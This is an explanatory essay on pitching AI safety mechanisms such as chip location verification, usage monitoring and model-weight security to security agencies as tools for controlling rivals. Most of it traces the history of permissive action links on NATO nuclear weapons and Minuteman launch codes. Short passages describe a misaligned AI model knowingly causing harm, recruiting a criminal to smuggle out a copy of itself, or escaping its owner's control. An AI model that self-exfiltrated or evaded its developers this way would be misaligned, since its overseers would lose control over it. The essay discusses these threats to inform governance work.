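# Pitching AI safety mechanisms to security agencies as tools for controlling other actors

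## What it means to sell a safety mechanism as a means of control

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because of faults in the systems or how people use them. Many of the measures its advocates want cost money, slow somebody down or need a law, so they look for powerful allies. Some have turned to security agencies, meaning the government bodies responsible for defence, intelligence and export control, and the congressional committees that oversee them. To win these bodies over, advocates often use the control framing, which means presenting a safeguard as a way to restrain another actor, such as a foreign rival, while saying little about preventing accidents at home.

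The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, drew wide attention in 2023 with a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its lobbying affiliate, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, campaigns for the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make exporters verify where advanced AI chips end up. The Action Fund's September 2025 pitch, *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, opens with a quotation from Senator Tom Cotton on keeping chips from "the Chinese Communists". It then cites Chinese hypersonic-missile simulations, the surveillance of Uyghurs and American chips in Russian military equipment, and gives a figure of about 140,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024. It does not mention extinction or the chance that an American company might lose control of its own system. When the Action Fund formally endorsed the bill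 in March 2026, it added that location checks could work "without kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes".

One measure can serve both safety and control. A government that knows where the chips are also has some idea of who could train a dangerous model, but the argument the agencies heard was about China.

### Accident safety and use control

Nuclear engineers had to separate two kinds of danger. In the first, a loading truck drops a bomb on the tarmac, and the impact or a fire afterwards could set it off. In the second, a pilot decides to take off and use a working bomb without orders. A sturdier bomb doesn't help in the second case, because the weapon would work as designed. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, calls the features that prevent disasters in accidents "safety" features and those that prevent disasters from deliberate misuse "control" features.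 The terms used from here on are accident safety and use control.

Preventing accidents and controlling who can use a weapon call for different engineering. Modern American warheads contain switches called strong links, which keep electrical energy away from the detonators until they receive a particular sequence, generally of 24 steps, that no crash or fire is likely to produce by chance. A single wrong step locks the switch. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, notes that this sequence is unclassified. It doesn't need to be secret because the switch only has to guard against accidents. A permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock that blocks arming until somebody enters the right code, has to stop people who might try to find that code. The code must therefore stay secret, and deciding who gets it is a question of power that accident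 prevention doesn't raise.

The dropped bomb corresponds in AI to a misaligned model, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. The rogue pilot corresponds to a working model in the wrong hands, perhaps because a thief copied it or because a paying customer uses it to write malicious code. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), *AI safety* in the narrow sense covers the first case and *AI security* covers the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise separates malfunctions from misuse. It adds systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy and fit neither half of the nuclear scheme.

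The comparison is also loose because a misaligned system might have plans, whereas a falling bomb has none. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Harm the system does not realise it is causing falls into a separate class, "mistakes", which is closer to the loading truck. The paper distinguishes misuse from misalignment by which actor has the bad intent, since defences against a hostile person differ a good deal from defences against a hostile machine. It also gives a mixed case, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. Misalignment therefore belongs with accidents in the sense that no human meant the harm, but some of the precautions resemble those taken against a spy.

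### Always and never

Preventing unwanted use is difficult because the weapon must still work when it is needed. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) explain in *Pressing the Button* that nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch without such an order. The official American definition of use control, in the Department of Energy's *Use Control*, includes both requirements, pairing "timely authorized use" with precluding or delaying an unauthorized detonation.

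The two aims conflict over who should hold the codes. Elliott points out that if only the top command holds them, an enemy can make the whole stockpile useless by destroying that headquarters or cutting its communications. Giving copies to commanders further down solves that problem, but each extra holder might leak the code or use it without orders, and no arrangement in between removes both risks.

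Military organisations tend to settle nearer "always", mainly because of deterrence. An enemy must believe that retaliation will follow even a successful surprise attack, so any doubt about whether the weapons will work weakens the threat. The scholar Scott Sagan, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, describes political leaders also requiring commanders to be able to strike at any time of day, 365 days a year. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer whose views appear in Burr (2014), *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, held that command of the most destructive American forces had leaned "much more strongly toward always" for much of the Cold War and since. Another reason is probably that a lock that jams in wartime is a visible failure for which someone can be blamed, whereas nobody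 sees the accidents that a lock or a safer design prevents.

Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that states whose lower-level commanders can use nuclear weapons early in a crisis run a higher risk of unintended escalation, even if neither side crosses a declared red line.

American officials have now written a similar preference into policy on military AI. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, the head of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026), told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, President Trump ordered agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to ensure that no company or adversary could disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on, or materially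 modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, describe this as a demand for no "kill switches".

Yet Trump's order also requires controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor systems and take corrective action as needed. The government does want a way to stop a system that goes wrong, but it wants to control that mechanism itself.

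This helps to explain why advocates present safety mechanisms as means of control. A customer that ranks speed above alignment has little interest in a safeguard that might delay its own forces, but it may welcome one on somebody else's equipment, where a jam would do it no harm.

### Whose conduct the mechanism restricts

"Somebody else" covers several kinds of actor. Bellovin lists four threats that PALs were meant to guard against: enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies. He adds that the allies were the original motivation.

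A government that wants a safety mechanism might use it to control an adversary, an ally, an insider or itself. With AI, the adversary might be a Chinese laboratory running smuggled chips. An ally might be a friendly state that bought its chips legally and could resell them. An engineer with access to a company's most valuable files is an insider.

Nuclear policy includes proposals to bind the sponsor itself. Lewis and Tertrais suggest that Congress could require an American president, when time allows, to consult the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before ordering a nuclear strike. The advisers would have no veto, but the rule would still restrain the president, which a coded lock does not. In AI, a supplier's contract can similarly restrain a defence ministry by limiting what it may do with a model.

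### Three families of AI mechanism

The AI proposals differ in what they take hold of, which may be the hardware, the service or the model itself.

The "AI chips" in debates over chip controls are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) built for data centres. Supporters of the Chip Security Act say the bill has always focused on these products, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A GPU performs many simple calculations in parallel, which is most of the work in training and running a large model. Developers of the strongest models need thousands of these chips. An export control forbids the sale of listed goods to certain foreign buyers or destinations unless the government grants a licence. American controls aim to keep advanced chips away from rivals, but tens of thousands slip through each year, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location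 Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible because the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the rules, has so few resources.

Advocates therefore propose building part of the inspector's job into the product. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its firmware that reports on or restricts the chip's use. Location verification, which can use such a feature, only reports whether an exported chip is where its buyer said it would be. Offline licensing goes further and restricts use, since the chip works only while it holds a valid, time-limited cryptographic licence. Lawmakers have also looked beyond electronics, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes House committee text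 that counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism".

Usage monitoring works only when the activity passes through a provider's machines. Most customers never possess a leading model. They send requests to its developer's servers, or rent computing power from a cloud company and run software there. Either provider can check who the customer is, much as a bank does, and look for signs of dangerous work. It can then refuse a request, close the account or tell the authorities.

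Access restrictions reserve the strongest models for approved users and, above all, guard the models' weights against theft. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until a model performs well. They are the trained model, stored as computer files, so anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model out of its developer's sight and retrain it to drop its refusals. The developer cannot recall the copy. Agencies already have a role in protecting models. In NSPM-11, the White House directed defence and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies to protect cutting-edge AI. These partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and better security for data centres.

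### Four questions for every case

A lock on a bomb and an identity check at a cloud company have little in common technically. Four questions make them comparable.

Several parties may want the same mechanism for different reasons, and the one with the budget or the votes usually has the most say over which version gets built. For example, a sponsor who cares only about smuggling needs to know only where a chip is, while one who fears a dangerous training run would also want to know what the chip is computing.

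The key holder is the party that can permit or block use, and it need not be the sponsor. With chips, it might be the manufacturer or a government office. Some mechanisms have no key because they only pass information to someone who must then act by other means. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's version of location verification, companies give the government evidence of location.

The bound party is the one whose conduct the mechanism restricts. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authority, which is legal or political, from ability, which is physical. An allied pilot carrying an American bomb never had the authority to use it on his own, but he did have the ability. A lock takes away that ability without any change in the law. Identifying the bound party also shows who stays free to act as before, which may include the sponsor.

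The dangers that remain depend on where the mechanism sits in the system. Some devices both prevent accidents and control use. Elliott describes strong links as primarily safety devices, but because they physically interrupt the path to the detonators, they also obstruct a thief who lacks the proper signals. A coded lock only keeps an unauthorized user from arming the bomb. The conventional explosive inside can still go off in a crash and scatter plutonium.

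Some AI mechanisms help both to control other actors and to prevent loss of control over AI, while others help only with the first. Tight security around model weights hinders both foreign spies and a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out. A location check on an exported chip can expose a smuggler, but it gives no warning when an approved owner, in an approved data centre, trains a system that later escapes the owner's control.

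Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. For example, a model that reliably does what its user wants could help a terrorist. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid adding to this risk. To reduce the danger from aligned systems, they suggest robustness, control methods that limit what an AI system can do, and especially good governance.

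## Combination locks for nuclear weapons in NATO, 1960 to 1964

In the 1950s American planners feared that a Soviet tank army would overrun Western Europe, and stationing enough American troops there to stop one was politically impossible. NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and several European countries, relied instead on American nuclear weapons, many of which went to allied units. The ally supplied the aircraft or missile and its crew. American soldiers kept custody of the warhead, and by law only the American president could authorize its use. The idea of locking the weapons came from a different worry and slightly predates the permissive action link, which is usually attributed to distrust of these custody arrangements.

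Fred Iklé studied how a nuclear weapon might go off without orders while working at RAND, then an Air Force think tank. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958) proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and adding more environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from firing until it has met the conditions of a real attack, such as flight towards a target. In a recollection reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, he wrote that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that sometimes one person, "say an airman" (presumably an American), could have set one off alone. He argued that deterrence works on enemies but cannot dissuade a madman.

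Engineers were working on the problem too. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by a retired Sandia engineer, dates a research programme at the Livermore weapons laboratory to about 1958, some two years before any politician asked for a lock, and connects it partly to Iklé's work.

### The inspection tour of 1960

The political demand came from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a committee of both houses of Congress with a legal duty to oversee the nuclear weapons programme. American law barred the president from giving another country possession of a warhead in peacetime, and throughout 1960 the committee quarrelled with the Eisenhower administration over whether he was doing so anyway. One quarrel was about the administration's plan to mount the Genie, a nuclear air-to-air rocket, on British interceptors before any fighting began.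 The committee's strong objections stalled the plan.

In November and December 1960 a subcommittee led by Representative Chet Holifield inspected 15 nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. State Department officials suspected that many of the members had found what they hoped to find.

Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went along as scientific adviser. At one base he saw fighter-bombers on Quick Reaction Alert, loaded with American nuclear bombs and ready to take off on about five minutes' notice. The planes had German Iron Crosses on them. Agnew described the scene in a 2005 interview, published as *Interview with Harold M. Agnew* (Palevsky 2007). The only American protection he saw was one soldier, eighteen or nineteen years old, with a rifle. Agnew asked him what he would do if the four pilots came out and got into their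 aircraft. In Burr's version, taken from a Sandia documentary, the soldier was unsure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs. In the 2005 interview, Agnew remembered only asking whether the soldier would shoot something.

These are old memories and the details vary between tellings, but Holifield described much the same situation at the time. In September 1962 he held a closed session with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who was about to take over NATO's military command in Europe. According to the transcript of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield said that custody had for all practical purposes passed to friendly nations and that the Americans kept "just a token custody". He worried less that a loyal ally would start a war than that an ally might turn disloyal or lose control of its own officers. He was most concerned about countries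 with unstable governments or strong Communist infiltration, where he saw a risk of espionage, sabotage or a "Colonel's Revolt".

The subcommittee's top-secret study reached the new Kennedy administration early in 1961. It treated the existing custody system as a fiction and laid out six replacements, from complete American possession to giving the weapons outright to individual allies. The members wanted new ways of arming and disarming weapons to prevent misuse. They also wanted two American guards with every weapon in transit, separate American vehicles for evacuating warheads in an emergency, and a second communications network in case political indecision held up the first. They opposed building the planned Jupiter missile sites in Turkey and suggested giving NATO Polaris missiles instead.

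The members also thought an accident was becoming more likely, and found that too few Americans in Europe were trained to deal with the aftermath. But they judged every operational problem in light of the host country's political stability, and they seemed to assume that only Britain could be relied on for land-based weapons. They even asked whether the whole alliance needed re-evaluation. They wanted tighter control over the allies, but they also worried that the complications of an alliance might stop the United States from using weapons it wanted to use on its own.

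### How a safety switch became a lock

Agnew could suggest a remedy quickly because he already knew about most of the technology it needed. Earlier in 1960, according to Stevens, he had been briefed by Leon Smith and Don Cotter, two engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. They described new electrical safety components meant to prevent accidental detonation. Environmental sensors that detected flight suited bombs and missiles, but not demolition charges, which soldiers carry into place. Donald Wilkes, another Sandia engineer, had invented an electromechanical switch that could be used for these charges instead. It closed only after receiving a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Stevens calls this series a code, "but not in a cryptographic sense", since it guarded only against accidents.

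After the tour, Agnew connected the switch with the committee's complaint about custody. If the Americans kept the series of pulses to themselves, the switch would work as a lock as well as a safety component.

The switch sat inside the weapon's case and was normally open, which broke the arming circuit. To close the switch, the custodians connected a portable decoder and entered a four-digit number, and the equipment sent the matching pulses. Two people could each hold part of the number so that neither could unlock the weapon alone. They had to unlock it on the ground, before anyone committed the weapon to a target. The lock could therefore keep a German pilot from taking off with a usable bomb, but it could not prevent him from using a bomb that had been unlocked before takeoff.

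Sandia kept the hardware for safety and use control separate and assigned the two subjects to different parts of the organization. Stevens explains that the two functions call for opposite timing. A safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way, because an accident can still happen until then. A use-control switch should close as soon as a valid order arrives, or the unit will not be ready to fight. The main improvements to weapon safety in fires and crashes came years later.

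Agnew and Cotter built a rough working model of the lock and took it to the Joint Committee, whose staff director, James Ramey, had arranged the hearing. In rehearsal, Agnew would give an order and announce that the red light was about to come on, but in front of the committee the green one came on instead. "Didn't work but we didn't tell them," he told Palevsky. He said he stopped predicting the colour, waited to see which light appeared, and then explained what it meant. If he remembered correctly, he and Cotter hid a fault in the lock the first time the committee saw it.

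Sandia staff later gave many more briefings in Washington. Their demonstration kit, with its controller and power supplies, weighed about 25 pounds, and they took it as hand luggage on the daily flights from Albuquerque.

Stevens says that Sandia's people first called the device a "Prescribed Action Link" but that the armed services insisted on "Permissive", which sounds as if the device lets an officer act rather than dictating what he does. Bellovin gives the original name as "Prohibited Action Link", which would have sounded even more restrictive. The 1962 transcript supports Stevens, because Holifield mentions that he had planned a hearing on the "Prescribed Action Link". "Prescribed" and "Permissive" seem to have both been in use for a while, since officials were already writing "permissive link" in October 1961.

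### Objections from the armed services

Agnew remembered the military objecting that the lock implied distrust of the officers who held the weapons, and that the code might never come. He replied that the lock was meant to stop a unit in that situation, because a unit without a code had no orders and was not supposed to go.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, at first found the custody and control of nuclear weapons satisfactory and saw no need for changes. They took this position in one of two Defense Department papers that John Pender of the State Department reviewed in July 1961, according to OpEd News' *The U S Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of document summaries by the National Security Archive. After his review, Pender felt that units in the field would use their weapons when and how they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

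Marvin Stern, a Defense Department research official, wrote the other paper. He argued that there was a "finite probability" of a weapon going off by accident, and proposed interlocks to keep weapons untriggered. A mechanical interlock could prevent unauthorized use and make weapons somewhat safer. He conceded that it would not stop a field commander from using nuclear weapons too early, presumably because the commander could open it. An electronic interlock could do more but was years from development. Pender was only partly persuaded. He objected that no interlock would keep somebody from seizing a weapon, but granted that it would remove the main reason for doing so.

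Three high-level groups studied the matter between the spring of 1961 and the following winter. According to Stevens, some of the studies concluded that guards and procedures were enough and recommended no new hardware. Kennedy, anxious about the confrontation with the Soviet Union in Berlin, asked on 31 August 1961 for urgent measures to strengthen control over the weapons in Europe. In *NATO Nuclear Safeguards* (1961), Secretary of State Dean Rusk passed on the preliminary answer from a task force under General Earle Partridge. The task force considered American-held weapons adequately protected against accidents and seizure, but it wanted stronger custody for weapons meant for allied units. It also asked for priority for the "permissive link", whose combination custodians would receive only when someone authorized firing.

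The same task force feared that headquarters and communications in Europe were so vulnerable that an enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorize their use. This was the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, and a lock could only make it worse. The critics had a good case on this point, and their dislike of being distrusted doesn't weaken it.

Major General John D. Stevenson of the Air Force saw an advantage that the other officers had missed. He told Agnew that without locks he had to keep his weapons together under guard, but with locks he could disperse his forces and stop worrying that somebody would use a weapon without permission. Bellovin reports that similar reasoning eventually persuaded the generals, because locked weapons could go nearer the front without the risk of Soviet troops capturing and using them. The lock appealed to these officers because it let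 them do more with nuclear weapons. That may be sensible for one weapon, but moving many forward also exposes more of them to capture and to transport accidents.

### Wiesner's five alternatives

For some time nobody in authority had decided what the lock should do. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, visited the laboratories and reported in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962) that the scientists were setting their own objectives. Sandia had a simple combination lock, intended first for the Jupiter missiles in Europe. It would cause a delay of two to four hours for an intruder who knew how to take a warhead apart, but it gave no protection against tampering or sabotage. Livermore was working on a much more elaborate system that took into account an ally seizing a weapon, a "psychotic" trying to fire one, a saboteur and a thief. It would take several years to perfect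 and would not fit existing weapons. Taylor thought both laboratories needed to know which weapons to protect, how soon, and where in the chain of command the code would be kept.

In a memorandum of 29 May 1962, now attached to The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four purposes a lock might serve, each technically harder to achieve than the one before. It could guard against a single psychotic individual, or it could meet the legal and political requirements of American control. It could also prevent unauthorized use "by our own or allied military forces" during high tension or combat. The hardest was to make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had taken it by force.

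Wiesner thought that existing measures already met the first aim at least in part. The last could not be met until somebody developed a weapon that would destroy itself when tampered with. He left the legal and political requirements out of his review. He asked what the best available equipment could do and how quickly the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built the weapons, could install it, without choosing an objective. He concluded that the equipment would give further and "probably decisive" protection against psychotic individuals and would also deter unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons.

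Most aircraft bombs and the longer-range missiles would get the electromechanical lock. Some bombs could not easily take one, so for the time being a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed in order to arm. Troops would keep the plugs for these bombs, for short-range missiles such as the Honest John and for the 8-inch artillery shell in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no specific hardware to offer for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear missile that might go to troops far forward. Arguably this weapon most needed a lock, since a frightened front-line unit would have it.

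The AEC costed five programmes of increasing breadth:

| Alternative | Weapons covered | Installation complete | Total cost | Cost in fiscal year 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million | $7.8 million |
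| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces, British systems included | December 1963 | $10.2 million | $8.7 million |
| IV | The same, plus American forces' weapons committed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million | $10.7 million |
| V | The same, plus American weapons based in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million | $10.7 million |

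Alternative III would have covered every weapon that an ally might misuse. Expanding it to Alternative V, the widest programme, added eight months and $13.2 million, so more than half of that programme's cost went on weapons that American forces operated themselves.

To reassure the military, Wiesner pointed out that commanders could keep the combinations at any level they liked. In an emergency, the government could release them to the American custodian with the field unit, which would restore the readiness and control that existed before the locks. He made this point twice, clearly to answer the fear that a unit would go into battle with weapons it could not use, but it also shows that the locks' effect depended more on policy than on the hardware. Under the loosest policy, with the custodian holding the combination, the lock left American units much as they were. It still restrained allied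 pilots, who now had to get the combination from an American officer, where before they only had to get past a sentry.

### The order, and whom it was aimed at

Kennedy chose Alternative V, signing National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160) on 6 June 1962, eight days after Wiesner wrote. The order covered all nuclear weapons sent or due to be sent to NATO commands, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". In it, Kennedy also told the AEC to begin urgent research on better devices. The administration asked Congress for a supplementary $23.3 million.

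Bellovin calls control over allies the "original motivation" for the locks. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver covered the locks' history in their book *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), before the release of Wiesner's memorandum, which mentions "our own" forces. Documents released since then allow a closer test of Bellovin's claim.

A good deal of evidence supports Bellovin. Agnew was alarmed about German pilots, and the Joint Committee about unstable host governments. Partridge's task force found fault only with the custody of weapons meant for allies. In September 1962 Holifield told Lemnitzer that the order had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated". He objected to locks on American ships and on other weapons completely in American hands, where he expected them only to obstruct or delay. His committee had wanted the locks used "in a discriminatory way", against saboteurs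 and spies, with control in American hands. Lemnitzer agreed. By then the Joint Chiefs accepted that the locks were useful "in certain areas", to prevent other nationals from misusing a weapon. They wanted a very careful look before locks were put on weapons strictly in American custody, since American troops might be "disarmed in effect" if a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the code. Holifield, who had visited a base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris, welcomed this.

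In July 1961 the Chiefs wanted no changes. By September 1962 they were willing to accept locks on weapons that foreigners might handle, but they still resisted locks on weapons that only American forces handled.

But the White House issued a much broader order than either Congress or the Chiefs wanted. One reason may have been concern about how American troops would act in a crisis. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy on NATO, had argued that without effective safeguards a conventional battle might escalate automatically into nuclear war. That could happen whatever the nationality of the front-line unit. Rusk reminded Kennedy of the argument in October 1961, and Wiesner's third objective reflects the same concern. Burr also gives a broader motive than Bellovin does, citing worry about the unauthorized or accidental use of American weapons in Europe.

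Kennedy may also have locked American weapons partly so that Germans and Italians would not feel singled out. Holifield complained that officials from the White House, the Defense Department and the State Department kept insisting on "uniformity", meaning that the United States should not visibly treat one NATO member differently from another. These officials had recently decided not to assign two-stage (thermonuclear) weapons to allied alert units, and then took such weapons away from the American alert units too. They may have reasoned the same way about the locks, but Holifield did not say that this was why the order covered American weapons, and NSAM 160 gives no reason. It does direct the defence secretary to consult Rusk about the "political problems" of having some weapons assigned to American forces and others to allies.

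So Bellovin's claim holds for the committee that first pushed for the locks, but not for the idea itself, which came from Iklé's concern with unauthorized acts and from a Sandia component for preventing accidents. The claim also only partly explains Kennedy's decision. Fear of allied misuse probably made the purchase possible, but an administration that cared only about the allies would have stopped at Alternative III. Kennedy's administration had wider worries and used the opportunity to restrict American forces as well.

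Locks also offered a way around a legal problem. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the Atomic Energy Act was being evaded while most of Congress believed it was being obeyed, and he wanted either the practice or the statute changed. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy also wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law". Eisenhower's officials had refused to propose an amendment because it might limit their freedom of action. A lock gave the Americans some real control to match what they already claimed on paper, without amending the Act.

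### Installation and the allies

Stevens says the first hardware, modification kits for missiles, reached the Air Force units with custody of the weapons only about seven months after the AEC released the money. Cotter and Smith went to Europe to help American officers set up a system for managing the codes and releasing them on the president's authority. Then the batteries and their chargers began to fail. Two more Sandia engineers, Ken Flynn and Gene Ives, took over in the field, worked on the faults with the troops and sent what they learned back to the designers. Stevens credits them with easing some of the military's extreme resentment.

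Lemnitzer (1962) informed the White House in *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* that the Joint Chiefs had submitted an installation schedule for the wider programme on 11 August 1962. Two Sandia technicians who had joined a survey of NATO weapons had helped to produce one new device in six weeks. The order also led the Pentagon to examine its communications. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, commissioned a study of the network from each weapon site up to the American headquarters in Europe, and the headquarters was told to test the normal chain of command by sending unannounced practice release messages down it. These checks were useful regardless of the locks' merits, because a force that could not receive a code probably could not receive an order either.

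In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority. Wiesner estimated that Alternative V would be finished in August 1964. President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a Defense Department letter of July 1964 about modified installation of the devices, so officials were still adjusting the plan a month before that date. Bellovin found that some weapons in Greece or Turkey apparently still had no locks in 1974, although the two countries were hostile to each other and were among the places with the strongest original case for locks. In 1981, half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks.

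Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to allies because they worried about the weapons' security. According to the National Security Archive, the halt lasted until plans for the locks were under way. The locks therefore helped restart nuclear sharing, much as General Stevenson had hoped they would let him spread out his own forces.

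Italy's government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, meaning a say in whether it was fired. France was pressing for nuclear concessions that Washington had refused. Holifield had just read that gunmen had put bullets through President de Gaulle's car, and he opposed giving way to a country that might not outlast its leader. The permissive link met neither country's demands. The Americans kept the codes, so an Italian officer could not fire a locked weapon without their help, and Italy could not use the lock to stop the Americans from firing one.

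## American forces without locks, and the slower fight for accident safety

Kennedy's order of June 1962, NSAM 160, covered weapons sent or due to be sent to NATO commands. Most of the American arsenal was elsewhere, much of it with the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and intercontinental missiles. No German or Italian pilot could get near those weapons, so the argument that had persuaded Congress was no reason to lock them.

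SAC kept locks off its bombs for almost twenty years, according to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapon accidents. Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department from 1968, met the same hostility to locks when he toured American nuclear sites in Germany around that time. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, led the tour, and an Air Force officer who worked on safety made clear how much the military disliked Walske because of PALs. Marv Gustavson, a Livermore scientist who kept arguing for more advanced locks, could not get clearance to join the tour.

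Most naval weapons also lacked PALs. Missile submarines relied on procedures that required several people to act together. In 1970 Dick Shay, who reviewed weapon safety for the AEC, objected to the protection of the Polaris A3 missile because a knowledgeable sailor could launch one by tampering with the metal shields over the launch circuits. Two other reviewing bodies dropped the objection once the Navy proposed some immediate fixes, leaving Shay the only dissenter. He arranged a demonstration of how easily the shield gave way, and the Navy eventually had to spend millions of dollars on changes to the fleet. As late as 2005, Elliott's list of the locks on each American weapon had only "unknown" for the warheads on Trident submarine missiles.

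### Eight zeros

Robert McNamara believed he had put locks on the Minuteman, the missile that SAC kept in underground silos from 1962. In January 2004 he told Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, that he had personally seen to their installation. Blair's *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) reports that SAC did install the locks but quietly set them all to zeros so that they could never delay a wartime launch. Before a launch, crews were supposed to check that nobody had dialled in any other digit by mistake. McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". He may also have remembered his own role too favourably. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) indicates that in August of that year officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding on such devices for the missile.

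The story spread in the press in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Air Force whether it was true. The Air Force replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, that is, to prepare it to accept a launch command (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014).

Blair (2015) answered by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 edition, the normal setting for the eight thumbwheels on the enabling panel is 00000000. Its launch checklist has the crew turn a switch beside the thumbwheels and contains no step for entering a code. In the March 1978 edition, the crew must insert an unlock code before turning the switch.

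Perhaps neither side was lying. In the 1973 manual, turning the switch makes a "secure code" available to the next panel, which suggests that the equipment stored a real code and that the zeros were only the setting that let it through. If so, the Air Force could truthfully say that eight zeros never enabled anything. But use control depends on whether the crew needed a secret from outside, which the denial doesn't address. SAC's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, describes a project to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by taking the enable code out of the building. Until then, the crew had the code in the room with them, whatever its digits were.

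HuffPost pointed out that a launch also required simultaneous key turns and verified codes kept in a safe. This fairly corrects the idea that a spy could have started a war by dialling zeros. But the codes in the safe let an honest crew check whether an order was real, and would not have physically stopped a dishonest crew from launching.

The 1977 change had little to do with McNamara's worries. Blair had pressed the Air Force since 1974 to activate the locks to protect against terrorists, and he published an article on the subject in 1977. But according to SAC's history, the command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining officers would have to be on duty more often, so SAC wanted to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. This broke the rule that two people must always watch each other, and an unlock code sent from outside made up for the sleeping officer.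 SAC accepted the lock because it made this arrangement possible, much as the general had wanted locks so that he could disperse his weapons in Europe.

### Three crashes

In January 1961, at about the time Holifield's study reached the Kennedy administration, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three crew members died and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. The physicist Sidney Drell later concluded that a single switch in one of the bombs, which happened to stay off, had prevented a full nuclear explosion. Charlie Burks, a Sandia engineer, knew of about thirty other incidents in which that kind of switch had operated unintentionally.

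In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over a farming village. American crews shipped 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States, and Elliott puts the cost of the cleanup and later monitoring at $120 million. Two years later a B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, where the explosives in all four bombs went off. SAC then stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air. That decision probably did more than any device to reduce accidents. The military's list of its most serious accidents has 31 entries from 1950 to 1968 and one since.

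No accident has caused even a partial nuclear explosion of an American weapon. A coded lock would have made no difference at Palomares or Thule, where only the conventional explosive went off. At Goldsboro it would have added one more open switch to the arming circuit. That might have helped, but nobody at the time knew how such switches behaved in a burning wreck.

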